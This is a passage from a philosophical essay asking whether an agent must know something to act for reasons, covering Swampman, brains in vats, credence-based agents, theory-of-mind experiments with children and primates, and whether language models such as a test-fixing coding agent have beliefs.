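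Even on this view, the brain might know many things. It can do arithmetic, and it can work out that if the rabbit is behind the shed or under the hedge, and isn't behind the shed, it is under the hedge. It knows that it is trying to catch a rabbit and that it seems to see something white. It might even learn about the outside world. Siantonas imagines a simulation that contains the whole British Library, in which the brain "reads" an accurate biography of the Duke of Wellington.

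We could get an agent with no knowledge by adding a scientist who rolls dice every second to decide whether to scramble the brain's arithmetic, its inferences, and its sense of what it is trying to do and how things seem to it. By extraordinary luck, the dice never trigger the scrambling. The brain reasons as well as before, but at every moment it could very easily have been wrong about all of these things. If a belief that could so easily have been wrong is not knowledge, the brain knows nothing. Yet it still tries to reach the hedge because it believes that the rabbit is there, and that explanation seems unchanged.

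Someone who thinks the driver among the fake barns knows he is looking at a barn will probably say that this brain has knowledge too, but anyone who denies that the driver knows should take the brain seriously as a counterexample. It would not help to reply that reasoning requires knowledge of logic, because a person can infer that the rabbit is under the hedge without having any belief about the rule of inference she is using.

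The example depends on the brain being lucky. If the dice did come up and its thoughts were scrambled, so that it lost track of whether it was chasing the rabbit or running from it, we would have less and less reason to credit it with beliefs. It seems to matter that its mind works properly, even though it could easily have stopped working.

### A man formed by chance

In 1987 Davidson imagined the Swampman, a perfect physical replica of a man that comes into existence in a swamp by pure chance. In Siantonas's version, the Swampman seems to remember a childhood he never had. There is a dangerous bog in front of him. Light from it reaches his eyes, signals travel to his brain, and he walks round the bog.

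Davidson denied that the Swampman had thoughts. Teleosemantics implies the same, because nothing in the Swampman has an evolutionary history, so nothing in him has the function of representing bogs. If he has no beliefs, he does not act for reasons, and he is not a counterexample to the global requirement. Siantonas finds it more plausible that the Swampman believes there is a bog in front of him. The Swampman's brain takes in information and produces suitable behaviour in complex, open-ended ways, and Siantonas thinks this is enough for it to function as a cognitive system, whatever its origin. Similarly, a broken power cable can function as a belt although nobody made it for that purpose.

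The Swampman threatens the requirement if he can have beliefs but not knowledge. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga holds that a true belief is knowledge only if it comes from mental faculties that are functioning properly in a suitable environment. If proper functioning requires a history or a designer, the Swampman knows nothing, not even arithmetic, his own intentions or how things seem to him. Combined with a theory on which beliefs do not need a history, this view implies that he acts for reasons without knowing anything.

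Siantonas replies that knowledge depends on whether someone could easily have been wrong. Once the Swampman's eyes are working, he could not easily be wrong about a bog right in front of him, so he knows that it is there. This seems the better view, since it would be odd to accept that he sees the bog, thinks about it and steers round it, but deny that he knows about it because of how he came to exist. It is less clear what he knows in his first second. He already believes that seven and five make twelve, but he never learned it, and it is chance that he doesn't believe they make thirteen. He can soon check by counting, though, so any period without knowledge would be short.

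### Being able to know

The brain with the lucky dice may know nothing, but unlike a stone, it could know things. Siantonas's theory of content offers one account of this difference. It starts from Williamson's idea that when we value keeping a rule, we also value being disposed to keep it. Suppose someone promised to be in London by five. If they booked a train that should have arrived in good time, they deserve some credit even if it was late. If they tried to take a train to Manchester but misread the timetable and reached London by five anyway, they kept the promise but showed a bad disposition.

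Williamson's rule for belief is to believe something only if you know it. A person who reads the time from a slow clock breaks this rule, but she follows a disposition that gives her knowledge in normal cases. Siantonas counts a case as normal if it needs no special explanation, even if it is uncommon. A family might normally gather at Christmas even if snow, illness or a pandemic has prevented it in most years, because only the failures to meet need a special explanation. Some philosophers object that this idea is too loose, since lies and stopped clocks seem at least as normal as winning a lottery. Siantonas answers that a lottery works by picking a winner at random, so no particular ticket's win needs a special explanation, whereas a clock that shows the wrong time has departed from how clocks work.

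On Siantonas's theory, the correct interpretation of someone is the one on which she would know the most across normal cases, even if her actual circumstances are never normal. Siantonas contrasts this with counting actual knowledge, using the example of a traveller, Rogier, who is struck by a country's barns and coins the word "barnia" for them. On the first day he counts sixteen barnias, but all of them are facades. If we maximized what he knows that evening, we would have to say that "barnia" covers facades. On the fourth day he examines a facade and immediately thinks "This is not a barnia." Siantonas concludes that the word meant real barns from the start, because Rogier was always disposed to exclude facades once he recognised them, even though he had no chance to show it on the first day.

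Siantonas also argues that dispositions should matter because of what representations are for. A simple creature might find its way round a log by forming a new picture of its surroundings at every moment. Each picture only has to be accurate at that moment. A belief is more like a picture that the creature stores. Someone who believes that Ottawa is the capital of Canada will go on believing it for years without checking, so the belief does its job fully only if it is secure as well as true. Siantonas takes this to mean that beliefs aim at knowledge. Similarly, a mind that produces beliefs over a lifetime does its job by being well suited to produce knowledge. But such a mind can still fail to produce any, just as a fine cello may never take part in good music if the rest of the orchestra is always out of tune.

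This theory supports the view that a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has mostly false beliefs about the outside world. Its thoughts of chairs are about physical chairs, because those are what it would know about if it had a body and working eyes, as human brains normally do. It usually can't think about a particular person outside the vat, since many different women could have given it the experience of glimpsing a woman called Sally. The same reasoning seems to apply to the brain with the lucky dice, because brains don't normally face a scientist who might scramble their thoughts at any second.

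Siantonas also considers a replica brain that forms by chance inside a vat. It has never had a body and has no ancestors, so the normal cases for it are those in which the vat and the computer keep running smoothly. He suggests that its thoughts of chairs are about virtual chairs, the items that the computer keeps track of, and that it knows some things about them. Strangely, if a lifelong human brain in the next vat received exactly the same signals, it would be wrong about its chairs where the replica was right, even though the human brain has the more ordinary origin. Siantonas says we should not put much weight on such an extreme case, but it does suggest that the theory's verdicts depend heavily on what counts as normal for an agent.

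If the theory is right, premise 3 is false, because the contact with facts that gives beliefs their content is the ability to know those facts, and an agent can have this ability without using it. Siantonas accepts that only knowledge fully justifies an action, but thinks a belief that shows a disposition to know can excuse the action or make it rational in a weaker way. The brain that tries to run to the hedge would then have a reason for doing so, even if it knew nothing.

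### An agent with only degrees of belief

Some philosophers would object to premise 1 instead, because they think an agent can do without beliefs altogether. Suppose an agent has only credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. It never takes it that it will rain, but it has a credence of 0.4 that it will. It chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σᵢ Pr(*sᵢ*) × U(*a*, *sᵢ*)

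Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the ways things might be, Pr(*sᵢ*) is the agent's credence in each, and U(*a*, *sᵢ*) is how much the agent values the result of doing *a* if things are that way. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 whatever the weather, and getting wet has a utility of −5. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of −1, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0 = −2, so the agent takes it.

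This agent may know some things even if knowledge requires belief. The usual rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so the agent is as confident as it could be that it will either rain or not rain, and that seems to count as believing it and knowing it. The agent may also be certain of its evidence. When it learns *E*, the standard rule sets its new credence in any hypothesis *H* to Pr(*H* | *E*), its old credence in *H* given *E*, so its new credence in *E* is 1. However, another rule, from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows it to change its credences without becoming certain of any evidence. If it follows Jeffrey's rule, and we also allow it to be a little unsure of its logic, it need not be certain of anything. It wouldn't need to know its own intentions or credences either, since a credence of 0.4 can guide it even if it has no opinion about what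 its credences are.

Hawthorne and Stanley deny that rational action is only a matter of credences and utilities. They point out that we often criticise people for acting without knowledge. In one case, a chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. The assistant does something wrong if he takes it out without knowing whether it is done, even if it turns out to be. In another, a woman's husband is missing after a war. After five years, she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he returns, he can complain that she should not have remarried without knowing that he had died.

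A defender of credences can explain much of this. Looking at a cake takes almost no effort, so an assistant who is unsure should look. The returning husband's complaint may be about what his wife owed him rather than whether she acted rationally.

Hawthorne and Stanley have a better argument, which compares two sales of lottery tickets. In the first, someone sells a ticket for a cent because they reason that it will lose. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so this is plainly a bad decision. In the second, someone sells a ticket worth two dollars on average for five dollars, for the same reason. This is a good decision made for a bad reason. So a theory of which action is best does not settle what an agent may properly treat as a reason. Hawthorne and Stanley answer with their rule that an agent must know something to use it as a reason, and they add that knowing it is enough if the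 choice depends on whether it is true. They combine this with a version of expected utility in which the probabilities depend on what the agent knows, and everything the agent knows has a probability of 1.

The credence theorist can reply that both sellers made the same mistake by treating something very probable as certain, and that one of them was lucky. This explains what was wrong with their reasoning without mentioning knowledge.

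Giving knowledge a probability of 1 also seems to have the awkward consequence that if you know there are yams at home, you should be willing to bet your house against a cent that there are. Fantl and McGrath, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, defend a related principle, that if you know something, it is rational to act as if it is true. They conclude that what you know can depend on what is at stake, so you might stop knowing about the yams when someone offers you the bet. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest the same answer. They also suggest that taking such a bet could be right on a particular occasion but show a bad habit of mind, because the same person would take it when she only seemed to know. Credence theorists can avoid both answers by saying that you were never quite certain about the yams.

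Hawthorne and Stanley's treatment of partial belief matters more for the global requirement. Stephen Schiffer objected that a driver at a fork can sensibly turn left because she thinks the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, without knowing that it is. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that she can act on something else she knows, such as that three of the five people she asked told her to go left. On their view, whenever someone properly acts on a probability, she knows other things that make it probable. Fantl and McGrath similarly say that decision theory needs rational credences, not just whatever degrees of confidence an agent happens to have. If credences are rational only in light of evidence, and an agent's evidence consists of what it knows, as Williamson holds, then an agent that knew nothing would have no rational credences.

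An agent that knew nothing could still have credences and act on them, just as Hannah could act on a hunch about the restaurant. So even a successful case for Hawthorne and Stanley's rule wouldn't establish that an agent must know something to act for reasons.

Hawthorne and Stanley also note that we can predict what many ordinary artifacts will do by crediting them with partial beliefs and desires, but they deny that this entitles us to say the artifacts have reasons. They seem right. A heating controller might store the number 0.4 under the label "frost", multiply it by a cost and switch on the boiler. If somebody typed in the number at the factory and no change in the weather could alter it, there would be little reason to call it a degree of confidence. The umbrella carrier's 0.4 is different if it would rise when the clouds gathered and fall when they cleared.

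### The version that survives

As originally stated, the global requirement is probably false. It faces an apparent counterexample in the brain with the lucky dice, and none of the arguments for it shows that an agent must actually know something. A weaker version fits all the cases better:

> An agent can act for reasons only if it is able to know some things, meaning that its ways of forming and revising its beliefs or credences would give it knowledge in conditions that are normal for it.

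The lifelong brain in a vat and the brain with the lucky dice meet this condition, and so does Swampman unless knowledge requires a history. An agent with only credences can meet it if those credences respond to evidence well enough to amount to knowledge when the evidence is good. The heating controller with its fixed number does not meet it.

Even this requirement may be too strong. Shepherd and Carter used baseball to argue that an action can be intentional even if the agent often fails in similar circumstances. Perhaps a belief can likewise guide action even if the agent's beliefs are often wrong in similar circumstances. A creature's beliefs about its surroundings might be right only 60% of the time, even in the best conditions. Those beliefs would be too unreliable to count as knowledge, but when the creature jumps at what it takes to be a fly, it seems to do so for a reason. Acting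 for a reason would then require some ability to respond to facts, but not an ability to know them.

Such a creature could not do much, however. If a task takes ten steps, each guided by a separate belief that has a 60% chance of being right, the creature will get through all ten about 0.6% of the time. With beliefs that are right 99% of the time, it would succeed about 90% of the time. It could correct its mistakes only if it could tell when it had made one, and that would take more reliable beliefs than it has. So an agent may not strictly need to be able to know things to jump once at a fly, but it will almost certainly need to in order to carry out long tasks for reasons.

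## How people use knowledge to understand one another

Hornsby's case for the global requirement began with how we explain other people's actions. She thinks we understand someone who acts on a mistake only because we already understand people who act on facts. Psychologists have tested how children, adults and other primates make sense of one another's behaviour, and some have concluded that we recognise what others know more easily, and earlier in life, than what they merely believe.

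### The false-belief test

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", meaning an ability to attribute mental states to themselves and others. Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, traces much of the later research to their article and to replies by the philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, who recommended testing whether animals recognise ignorance and false belief. Suppose a chimpanzee expects a rival to go to where a banana is. It might be thinking about the rival's mind, or only about the banana. If the rival is wrong about where the banana is, a chimpanzee thinking about the rival's mind would expect it to go to the wrong place, while one thinking only about the banana would still expect it to go to the banana.

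Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner reported the first such test with children in 1983. Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* describes the story, which they acted out with puppets:

1. Maxi and his mother put a chocolate bar in a blue cupboard, and Maxi leaves.
2. While he is away, his mother takes out the chocolate, uses some of it in a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard.
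3. Maxi comes back and wants some chocolate.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it.

The right answer is the blue cupboard, where Maxi falsely believes the chocolate is. Peters writes in *Teleology and Mentalizing in the Explanation of Action* that three-year-olds consistently choose the place where the object really is in tests like this. Children usually start answering correctly at about four.

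Infants may do better on tests of false belief when nobody asks them a question. *Theory of mind* (Airenti, 2015) describes experiments that rely on children's spontaneous responses, in which even 15-month-olds seem to expect people to act on their false beliefs. But several attempts to repeat or extend the main infant results have failed, and psychologists disagree about what infants understand.

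False beliefs are so convenient for testing that psychologists have studied belief far more than knowledge. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Knowledge before Belief*, searched Google Scholar in January 2018 for work on theory of mind. They found 7,930 entries that mentioned a belief task, test or condition, but only 897 that mentioned a knowledge or ignorance task or test. (Jonathan Phillips, the first author, is a cognitive scientist and not the Phillips who applied Yablo's test to knowledge.)

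### Apes, monkeys and children

In their 2021 article, Phillips and colleagues argue that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. They look for four signs that an animal or child is attributing knowledge and not something else, such as seeing:

- It treats others as knowing only what it takes to be true.
- It does not treat a belief that is true by luck as knowledge.
- It can treat others as knowing things that it does not know itself.
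- It makes the same inferences whether the other individual saw something, heard it or worked it out.

In an experiment by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues, chimpanzees competed with another chimpanzee for hidden food. Sometimes the competitor saw where the food ended up. Sometimes it missed a move and had a false belief about the food's location. In a further condition, someone took the food out and put it back in the same container while the competitor could not see, so the competitor still had a true belief about where the food was. A human adult would expect that competitor to go to the right container. But the chimpanzees went for the better food more often in both conditions where the competitor had missed something, and they did not distinguish between the two. They seem to have been sensitive only to whether the competitor knew where the food was.

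Carla Krachun and colleagues tested whether apes can recognise that someone else knows more than they do. A human competitor saw which of two containers held food, but the ape did not. The containers then swapped places while both watched. When the competitor reached for one, the apes preferred the same one. They ignored his reach if they had seen for themselves that the food was in the other container, so they were not just copying him. If the containers swapped places while the competitor was not watching, he reached for the empty one. The apes failed to work out that they should choose the other container, but five-year-old children succeeded.

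Monkeys show a similar pattern. When rhesus monkeys had seen a person watch an object go into a box, they looked longer if she then reached into the wrong box, which suggests surprise. If the object had moved to another box while she was looking away, they looked equally long wherever she reached, so they apparently had no expectation about where someone with a false belief would reach.

The evidence about apes is less one-sided than the abstract of *Knowledge before Belief*, by Phillips and colleagues, suggests. The abstract concludes that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief. However, Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, describes a study by Christopher Krupenye and others in which great apes passed a test designed for infants, which records where the animals look as they anticipate what someone will do. Phillips and colleagues also call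 the evidence on whether apes attribute belief mixed. Their claim has stronger support for monkeys.

By about six months, human infants take account of what other people have seen. If someone repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, they expect her to keep choosing it, but not if a screen hid the other toy from her. Children start using "know" before "think". *The strange divergence between intuitive and reflective knowledge attribution* (Nagel, 2023) cites a finding that English-speaking children aged two to five use "know" in one of every 30 utterances. At three, many children can say whether somebody knows what is in a closed box, about a year before they pass false-belief tests like Maxi's.

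William Fabricius and colleagues changed the Maxi story so that Maxi's belief was true. Maxi's mother puts his chocolate in a red cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out, eats some and thinks about putting it in the green cupboard, but then puts it back in the red one. Phillips and colleagues count this as a Gettier case because Maxi is still right partly by luck. Children aged four to six, who are old enough to attribute knowledge, failed to predict where he would look. In a later study, children had no such difficulty when the experimenters changed the story so that the character knew where the object was.

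### Quick answers about knowledge

If adults worked out what someone knows by first working out what she believes and then making further checks, the time they needed would be

T(knows) = T(believes) + T(further checks),

so questions about knowledge should take longer to answer. In an experiment from 2018, participants read about people who had a true belief about something, had no belief about it, or believed something incompatible with it. They then had to decide as quickly and accurately as possible whether the person "knows" or "thinks" that it was so. They were faster with "knows", both when they attributed the state and when they denied it. French speakers were also faster with "sait" (knows) than with "pense" (thinks), although "pense" is the more common word.

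Participants might hesitate to say that someone "thinks" something she plainly knows, because "thinks" can suggest she is unsure. That could explain some of the delay, but not why they were also slower to deny that someone with no opinion "thinks" something. The result is good evidence against the simple sum above, but it doesn't rule out every role for belief, since people might recognise knowledge by a shortcut they acquired after years of thinking about beliefs.

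People will even say that someone knows something without agreeing that she believes it. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel asked participants about Kate, who has studied hard for an English history exam but loses confidence while taking it. She decides to "just guess" and correctly writes that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. The vast majority agreed that Kate knew the date, but only a small minority agreed that she believed it. Kate closely resembles the quiz contestant who some philosophers think has knowledge without belief. But participants may have taken "believed" to mean that she was confident, so their answers don't show that she lacked belief in the philosophers' broader sense.

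John Turri tested predictions of behaviour more directly. Participants read about someone who, for example, was following another person and either could or could not see where that person turned. They said what the follower knew, what he believed and what he would do. Their predictions were more closely related to their judgements about knowledge than to their judgements about belief. This supports the explanatory claim as a description of how people think, but people could rely on judgements about knowledge even if beliefs rather than knowledge caused behaviour.

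### What the experiments measure

Schlicht, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Teleology first*, think that Phillips and colleagues face a dilemma. If they use "knowledge" in a wide sense, which covers simple kinds of awareness of one's surroundings, they are comparing an undemanding kind of knowledge with a demanding kind of belief, so it's no surprise that knowledge comes first. If they use a narrow sense, the experiments don't support their claim. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, similarly answer their title's question "yes and no", depending on the kind of knowledge meant.

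Suppose Maxi sees a wrapped parcel go into a drawer, unaware that it contains his birthday present. He knows that the parcel is in the drawer, but not that his present is. A child who only registers what Maxi has seen could miss this distinction. To draw it, she has to think about how Maxi represents the object, which is also what makes attributing beliefs hard. So children may be able to track whether people have access to things before they can attribute knowledge proper.

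The experiments with lucky true beliefs may not answer this objection. The chimpanzees and children did not treat an accurate belief as enough, but they could have been tracking whether the other individual had seen the latest event. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* adds that it is far from obvious that failing to know a fact is a mental state. An animal that distinguishes a rival who knows from one who does not may therefore attribute a mental state only to the one who knows.

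*Knowledge before Belief* also doesn't cover all the evidence about child development. *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief* (2021) accepts that paper's arguments as sound but points to many cases in which children seem to attribute belief before knowledge.

Antilici, in *Knowledge First*, discusses an argument from a footnote by Williamson. If the concept of belief were part of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first, but they seem to acquire the concept of knowledge first. This would count against the traditional analysis if passing a test were the same as acquiring a concept. But the usual test of belief requires a child to set aside what she knows about the chocolate, while a test of knowledge does not. A three-year-old might have the concept of belief and fail the test because she cannot yet ignore the chocolate's real location.

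### Nagel on tracking knowledge

Psychologists routinely count knowledge as a mental state, along with belief and desire, but most philosophers do not. Nagel thinks the psychologists are right. The philosophers assume that we understand actions by attributing beliefs, which would make attributing knowledge redundant. Nagel replies that, on the evidence, the ability to track what others know seems to come before the ability to track what they believe, and to be a precondition for it.

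Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, agrees that attributing knowledge is quicker, but objects that Phillips and colleagues don't explain why. Part of the answer may be that an observer has fewer possibilities to consider. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no facts about a room. To track what a visitor knows, an observer sorts them into those he knows and those he doesn't, which can be done in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. To track what he believes, she has to allow that he might be right, be wrong or have no opinion about each fact, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Nobody works through such a list, but the numbers illustrate how much more information is involved in tracking beliefs. The observer can use her own picture of the room to represent what the visitor knows, but she needs a second picture if he has false beliefs.

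Like Stich, many philosophers resist calling knowledge a mental state because it depends on things outside the head. Nagel thinks this resistance comes from an illusion. We automatically notice where people are looking and which objects are in view, and use this to sense what they know. Since we are unaware of these calculations, the knowledge we sense seems to be wholly inside the person. Falling objects similarly seem to move by an impetus of their own, even though our intuitive predictions of their movements take gravity into account.

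In *The distinctive character of knowledge*, Nagel (2020) raises a difficulty for her own side. Anyone who knows something also has a true belief about it, so it is hard to say why an observer should see an action as driven by the knowledge and not by the true belief. Nagel thinks a simpler characterisation of knowledge than the one Phillips and colleagues use would solve this problem. In practice, only experiments in which the belief is true but is not knowledge separate the two possibilities, so the case for her side depends heavily on stories in which somebody puts an object back where it was.

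### Explaining actions by facts

Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler propose that young children explain actions without attributing either knowledge or belief. On their teleological account, a child explains an action by citing facts that make it a good thing to do. Peters gives the example of a woman who runs towards a train. The train is about to leave, running will help her catch it, and catching her train to work is desirable. These facts show why she should run, and the child expects people to do what they should.

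This explains why three-year-olds predict that Maxi will look in the green cupboard rather than somewhere random. He wants the chocolate, and the green cupboard is where he will find it. A child who relied only on what Maxi knows would realise that he doesn't know where the chocolate is, and so should make no prediction, like the monkeys. The table compares four simple strategies that a child might use.

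| The child's strategy | Someone moves the chocolate to a second cupboard | Someone takes the chocolate out and puts it back in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Maxi will do what the facts favour | Second cupboard | First cupboard |
| Maxi will succeed if he knows where it is | No prediction | No prediction |
| Maxi will go wrong if he doesn't know | First cupboard | Second cupboard |
| Maxi will act on his belief | First cupboard | First cupboard |

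The strategy that relies on facts fits the three-year-olds' answers. The assumption that people who don't know will go wrong fits the answers of older children, who pass the usual false-belief test but have trouble when someone puts the chocolate back. They might therefore pass the usual test without attributing a false belief. If so, the test doesn't reliably show when children come to understand belief, and they may do so even later than Phillips and colleagues suggest.

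Some behaviour of younger children is hard to fit into the table. When an adult tries to open an empty box, toddlers will fetch him the toy that used to be in it, apparently because they realise he wants it. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* asks how they could recognise his error unless they could represent the content of his false belief. A defender of teleology could say that they recall what he was looking for and see where it is now. This may explain why they fetch the toy, but it's less clear how it explains their recognising his mistake.

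Perner and Roessler think that from about four, children can take another person's perspective and ask what would be a good reason if the facts were as that person believes them to be. Perner and Frank Esken go further and call teleology "our standard way" of making sense of what people do, even in adulthood. Their example is Bernhard, a baker who gets up at three because he has to have the bread ready by seven. It seems natural to explain this without mentioning his mind.

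Peters replies that such explanations are shorthand for ones that mention mental states. It sounds very odd to say that the woman is running because that is the way to catch the train, but that she doesn't believe it is. This shows that the explanation implies something about her beliefs, but not that whoever gives it has first worked out what she believes. Someone who says that a match lit when he struck it implies that there was oxygen in the room, but he need not have thought about oxygen.

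It sounds just as odd to say, "She is running because the train is about to leave, but she doesn't know that it is." So ordinary explanations that cite facts may imply knowledge as well as belief, as the local requirement predicts.

Peters has a better objection to the general claim about adults. Most of the support for that claim concerns how children explain actions, and adults may not explain them the same way. Peters argues that studies in social psychology suggest adults mainly explain actions by attributing mental states. The appeal to perspectives also weakens the contrast between the two accounts. If seeing the chocolate's location from Maxi's perspective involves thinking that he believes it is in the blue cupboard, the teleological account of mistakes restates the usual account. If it involves less, defenders of the teleological account need to explain how adults can tell that this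 perspective is Maxi's and that it is wrong.

### Acting without awareness of one's reasons

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, suggests that different actions need different kinds of explanation. If you start running when you notice that the last bus is about to leave, you might be trying to reach the door in time, or to make the driver see you and wait. Or you might have had neither thought and only felt dismayed at the prospect of missing the bus. Even then, there could be a particular reason why you ran, without which you would have stayed put. Butterfill calls such an action "information-based but unreflective", and reserves "done for reasons" for actions that people perform partly because they find them reasonable.

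A person can begin an action without being aware of the reason for it, and become aware of that reason while still acting. For example, Ayesha finds herself kissing Tom to console him, without knowing why a kiss should console him. Then she works out why and carries on kissing him, now aware of her reason.

The distinction depends on what makes a consideration someone's reason. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers, so either fact could justify the purchase. Those Butterfill calls Mentalists hold that the content of the state of mind Ashwin acts on determines which fact was his reason. Teleologists, in Butterfill's sense, appeal to how the action works. On one version, Ashwin's reason is that Sarah likes lilies if two conditions hold: earlier gifts of lilies cheered people up because those people liked lilies, and that success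 explains why he buys lilies now. Teleology in this sense is a theory about agents, whereas Perner and Roessler's is about observers. Butterfill thinks each side is right about one kind of action.

Both sides accept that Ashwin needs a belief, or some other state that carries information. Butterfill notes that a Mentalist might also require him to know that Sarah likes lilies. A Teleologist doesn't need that condition, since the fact is his reason because of its part in the action's normal success. The local requirement is therefore more plausible for actions done with awareness of reasons. Infants, dogs and rats, which Butterfill thinks act purposively without reflecting on reasons, might respond to facts through states that fall short of knowledge. But the local requirement doesn't demand awareness of a reason *as* a reason either. The dog that hears its owner's key can meet it without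 thinking about reasons.

Some observers can predict an action without understanding why it is sensible. *Awareness of Belief* (Butterfill 2001) describes someone who can use a map to get around Bielefeld without understanding why following it works, because she doesn't grasp that it represents the town. Likewise, an observer who knows how people in Molly's state behave might predict that she will take an umbrella, but not understand why that state makes it sensible to take one. A chimpanzee that avoids food its rival has watched someone hide may also predict the rival's behaviour without understanding the reasons for it. The experiment would then show how chimpanzees predict behaviour, but not whether they understand it as reasoned action.

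### From interpreters to agents

If people learn to attribute knowledge before belief, that lends some support to Hornsby's view of how we understand mistakes, but the order of development isn't enough to establish it. Phillips and colleagues say that the ability to attribute belief could be independent of the ability to attribute knowledge. Nagel's stronger claim, that tracking belief requires tracking knowledge, is closer to what Hornsby needs, though it is still a claim about observers.

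Gerken, in *Representation and misrepresentation of knowledge*, warns that evidence that representing knowledge is primary is not evidence that knowledge itself is primary. People also misjudge who has knowledge. Nagel reports that after hearing that clocks sometimes stop, people no longer think a person who glances at a working clock knows the time. The clock and the glance are the same, so the change seems to be in the observers. Gerken points out that disagreement about what counts as knowledge makes experiments hard to interpret. If Maxi does know where his chocolate is after his sister moves it and puts it back, children who expect him to make a mistake are not tracking knowledge accurately.

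Phillips and colleagues argue that our ability to attribute knowledge is better suited to learning from others, so the reason we use it so readily may also have little to do with explaining actions. If you don't know which of two boxes contains a ball, realising that someone else does lets you ask her, even though you can't predict where she will look. Her reasons for believing something also matter much more for learning from her than for predicting what she will do next.

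The limits of three-year-olds and chimpanzees as interpreters don't show that agents must know things, even if, as interpretationists hold, what an agent believes depends on the best interpretation of its behaviour. The best interpreter need not share those limits. Maxi has a reason for opening the blue cupboard, even though a three-year-old may be unable to make sense of what he does. Adults can recognise his reason by attributing a false belief to him, and they could do the same for an agent with no knowledge at all, if there could be one.

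## Whether language models have beliefs or only produce plausible text

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. (A test is a short program that checks whether another program works.) The agent runs the test, which stops with a message that the file prices.csv does not exist. It lists the folder's contents, and the file is not there. It reads the code to see which columns the file should have, writes a new prices.csv with those columns, and runs the test again, and this time the test passes.

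The programmer will probably say that the agent recreated the file because it was missing. If this is reasoned action and the global requirement is true, the agent must know something. But someone who is convinced that language models know nothing can use the same requirement to conclude that the agent was not acting for reasons. Let R be the claim that the agent's behaviour is reasoned action, and K the claim that it knows something. According to the global requirement, K is true if R is, so both of these arguments are valid:

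- R is true, so K is true.
- K is false, so R is false.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a murder case to explain how to choose between such arguments. We suspect that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that the murderer must own a gun and Smith doesn't. If Smith has signed a confession, and the only reason to think he has no gun is that most people in the area don't, we should conclude that he owns one. If we suspect him only because he owed Jones money, and a careful search has turned up no gun, we should start to think he is innocent.

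For the coding agent, then, we need evidence for R that doesn't assume K, or evidence against K that doesn't assume R is false. The global requirement is probably too strong, but this makes little difference, because on the weaker version an agent must still be able to know some things, and people can disagree in the same way about whether language models can.

### Two explanations of the same commands

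We can explain the agent's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. It wants the test to pass. The error message leads it to believe prices.csv is missing, and the folder listing confirms this. It believes the test will pass if a suitable file exists, so it creates one and reruns the test to check.

The other explanation refers only to text. The agent's language model was trained on many records of programmers at work. In those records, commands to list a folder, create a file and rerun a test often follow a message about a missing file. So the model gives those commands a high probability, and the surrounding software runs them.

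This explanation has a general and a specific version, which are easy to confuse. The general version is only that the model computes probabilities for tokens from its weights and the preceding text. This is true of everything a language model does, so it conflicts with explaining the model's output by its beliefs only if nothing that computes such probabilities can have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever call the step from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text" the "just an X" fallacy, which is similar to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy.

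In the specific version, the agent follows a common sequence of commands without keeping track of whether the file is there. This competes with the explanation that the agent has beliefs, because the two predict different behavior. If the folder listing had shown a file called price.csv, an agent following the usual sequence would create a second file, while an agent that believed the right file was there under the wrong name would rename it or correct the code. If the programmer had mentioned that she deleted the file on purpose, to see how the program runs without it, an agent that wanted to do what she asked would change the program without recreating the file.

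If the agent handles such variations well, someone could still add another habit to the specific version for each variation. But as the habits multiply, they begin to look like a record of where the file is and what the programmer wants.

### From answers to knowledge to belief

Cappelen and Dever think we can establish that language models have beliefs without settling any theory of belief. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. Their argument begins with an observation: if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly. They then rely on several connections between mental abilities:

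- Anything that reliably gives correct answers to various questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
- Anything that knows things also believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and so has intentions and goals.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) presents a similar argument, from knowledge to belief, as the easiest way to argue that language models have beliefs. When the programmer asks why the test failed, the coding agent can tell her that prices.csv was missing. If the agent reliably answers such questions correctly, it knows why tests fail, so it has beliefs about them. This argument doesn't use the global requirement, because it infers knowledge from correct answers and not from reasoned action. If the argument works, K and R are both true.

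Cappelen and Dever offer the connections as evidence, not as an account of what knowledge or belief is. They accept that a system could give all the right answers and have no mind. But they say that this mere possibility undermines the evidence no more than the mere possibility of an innocent explanation does when we find someone standing over a corpse with a knife. They also consider a critic who grants that the chatbot Claude has answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that if correct answers are not evidence of knowledge, it is hard to see why teachers set exams.

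But a station departure board also reliably shows correct information about trains without knowing anything. Cappelen and Dever would presumably reply that the board doesn't understand questions, so their argument rests mainly on the observation that ChatGPT does. They defend this observation by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds. We almost never take a refrigerator to have a mind or a person to lack one, and they would put our accuracy at well over 99%. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that gave canned replies, fooled few people for long.

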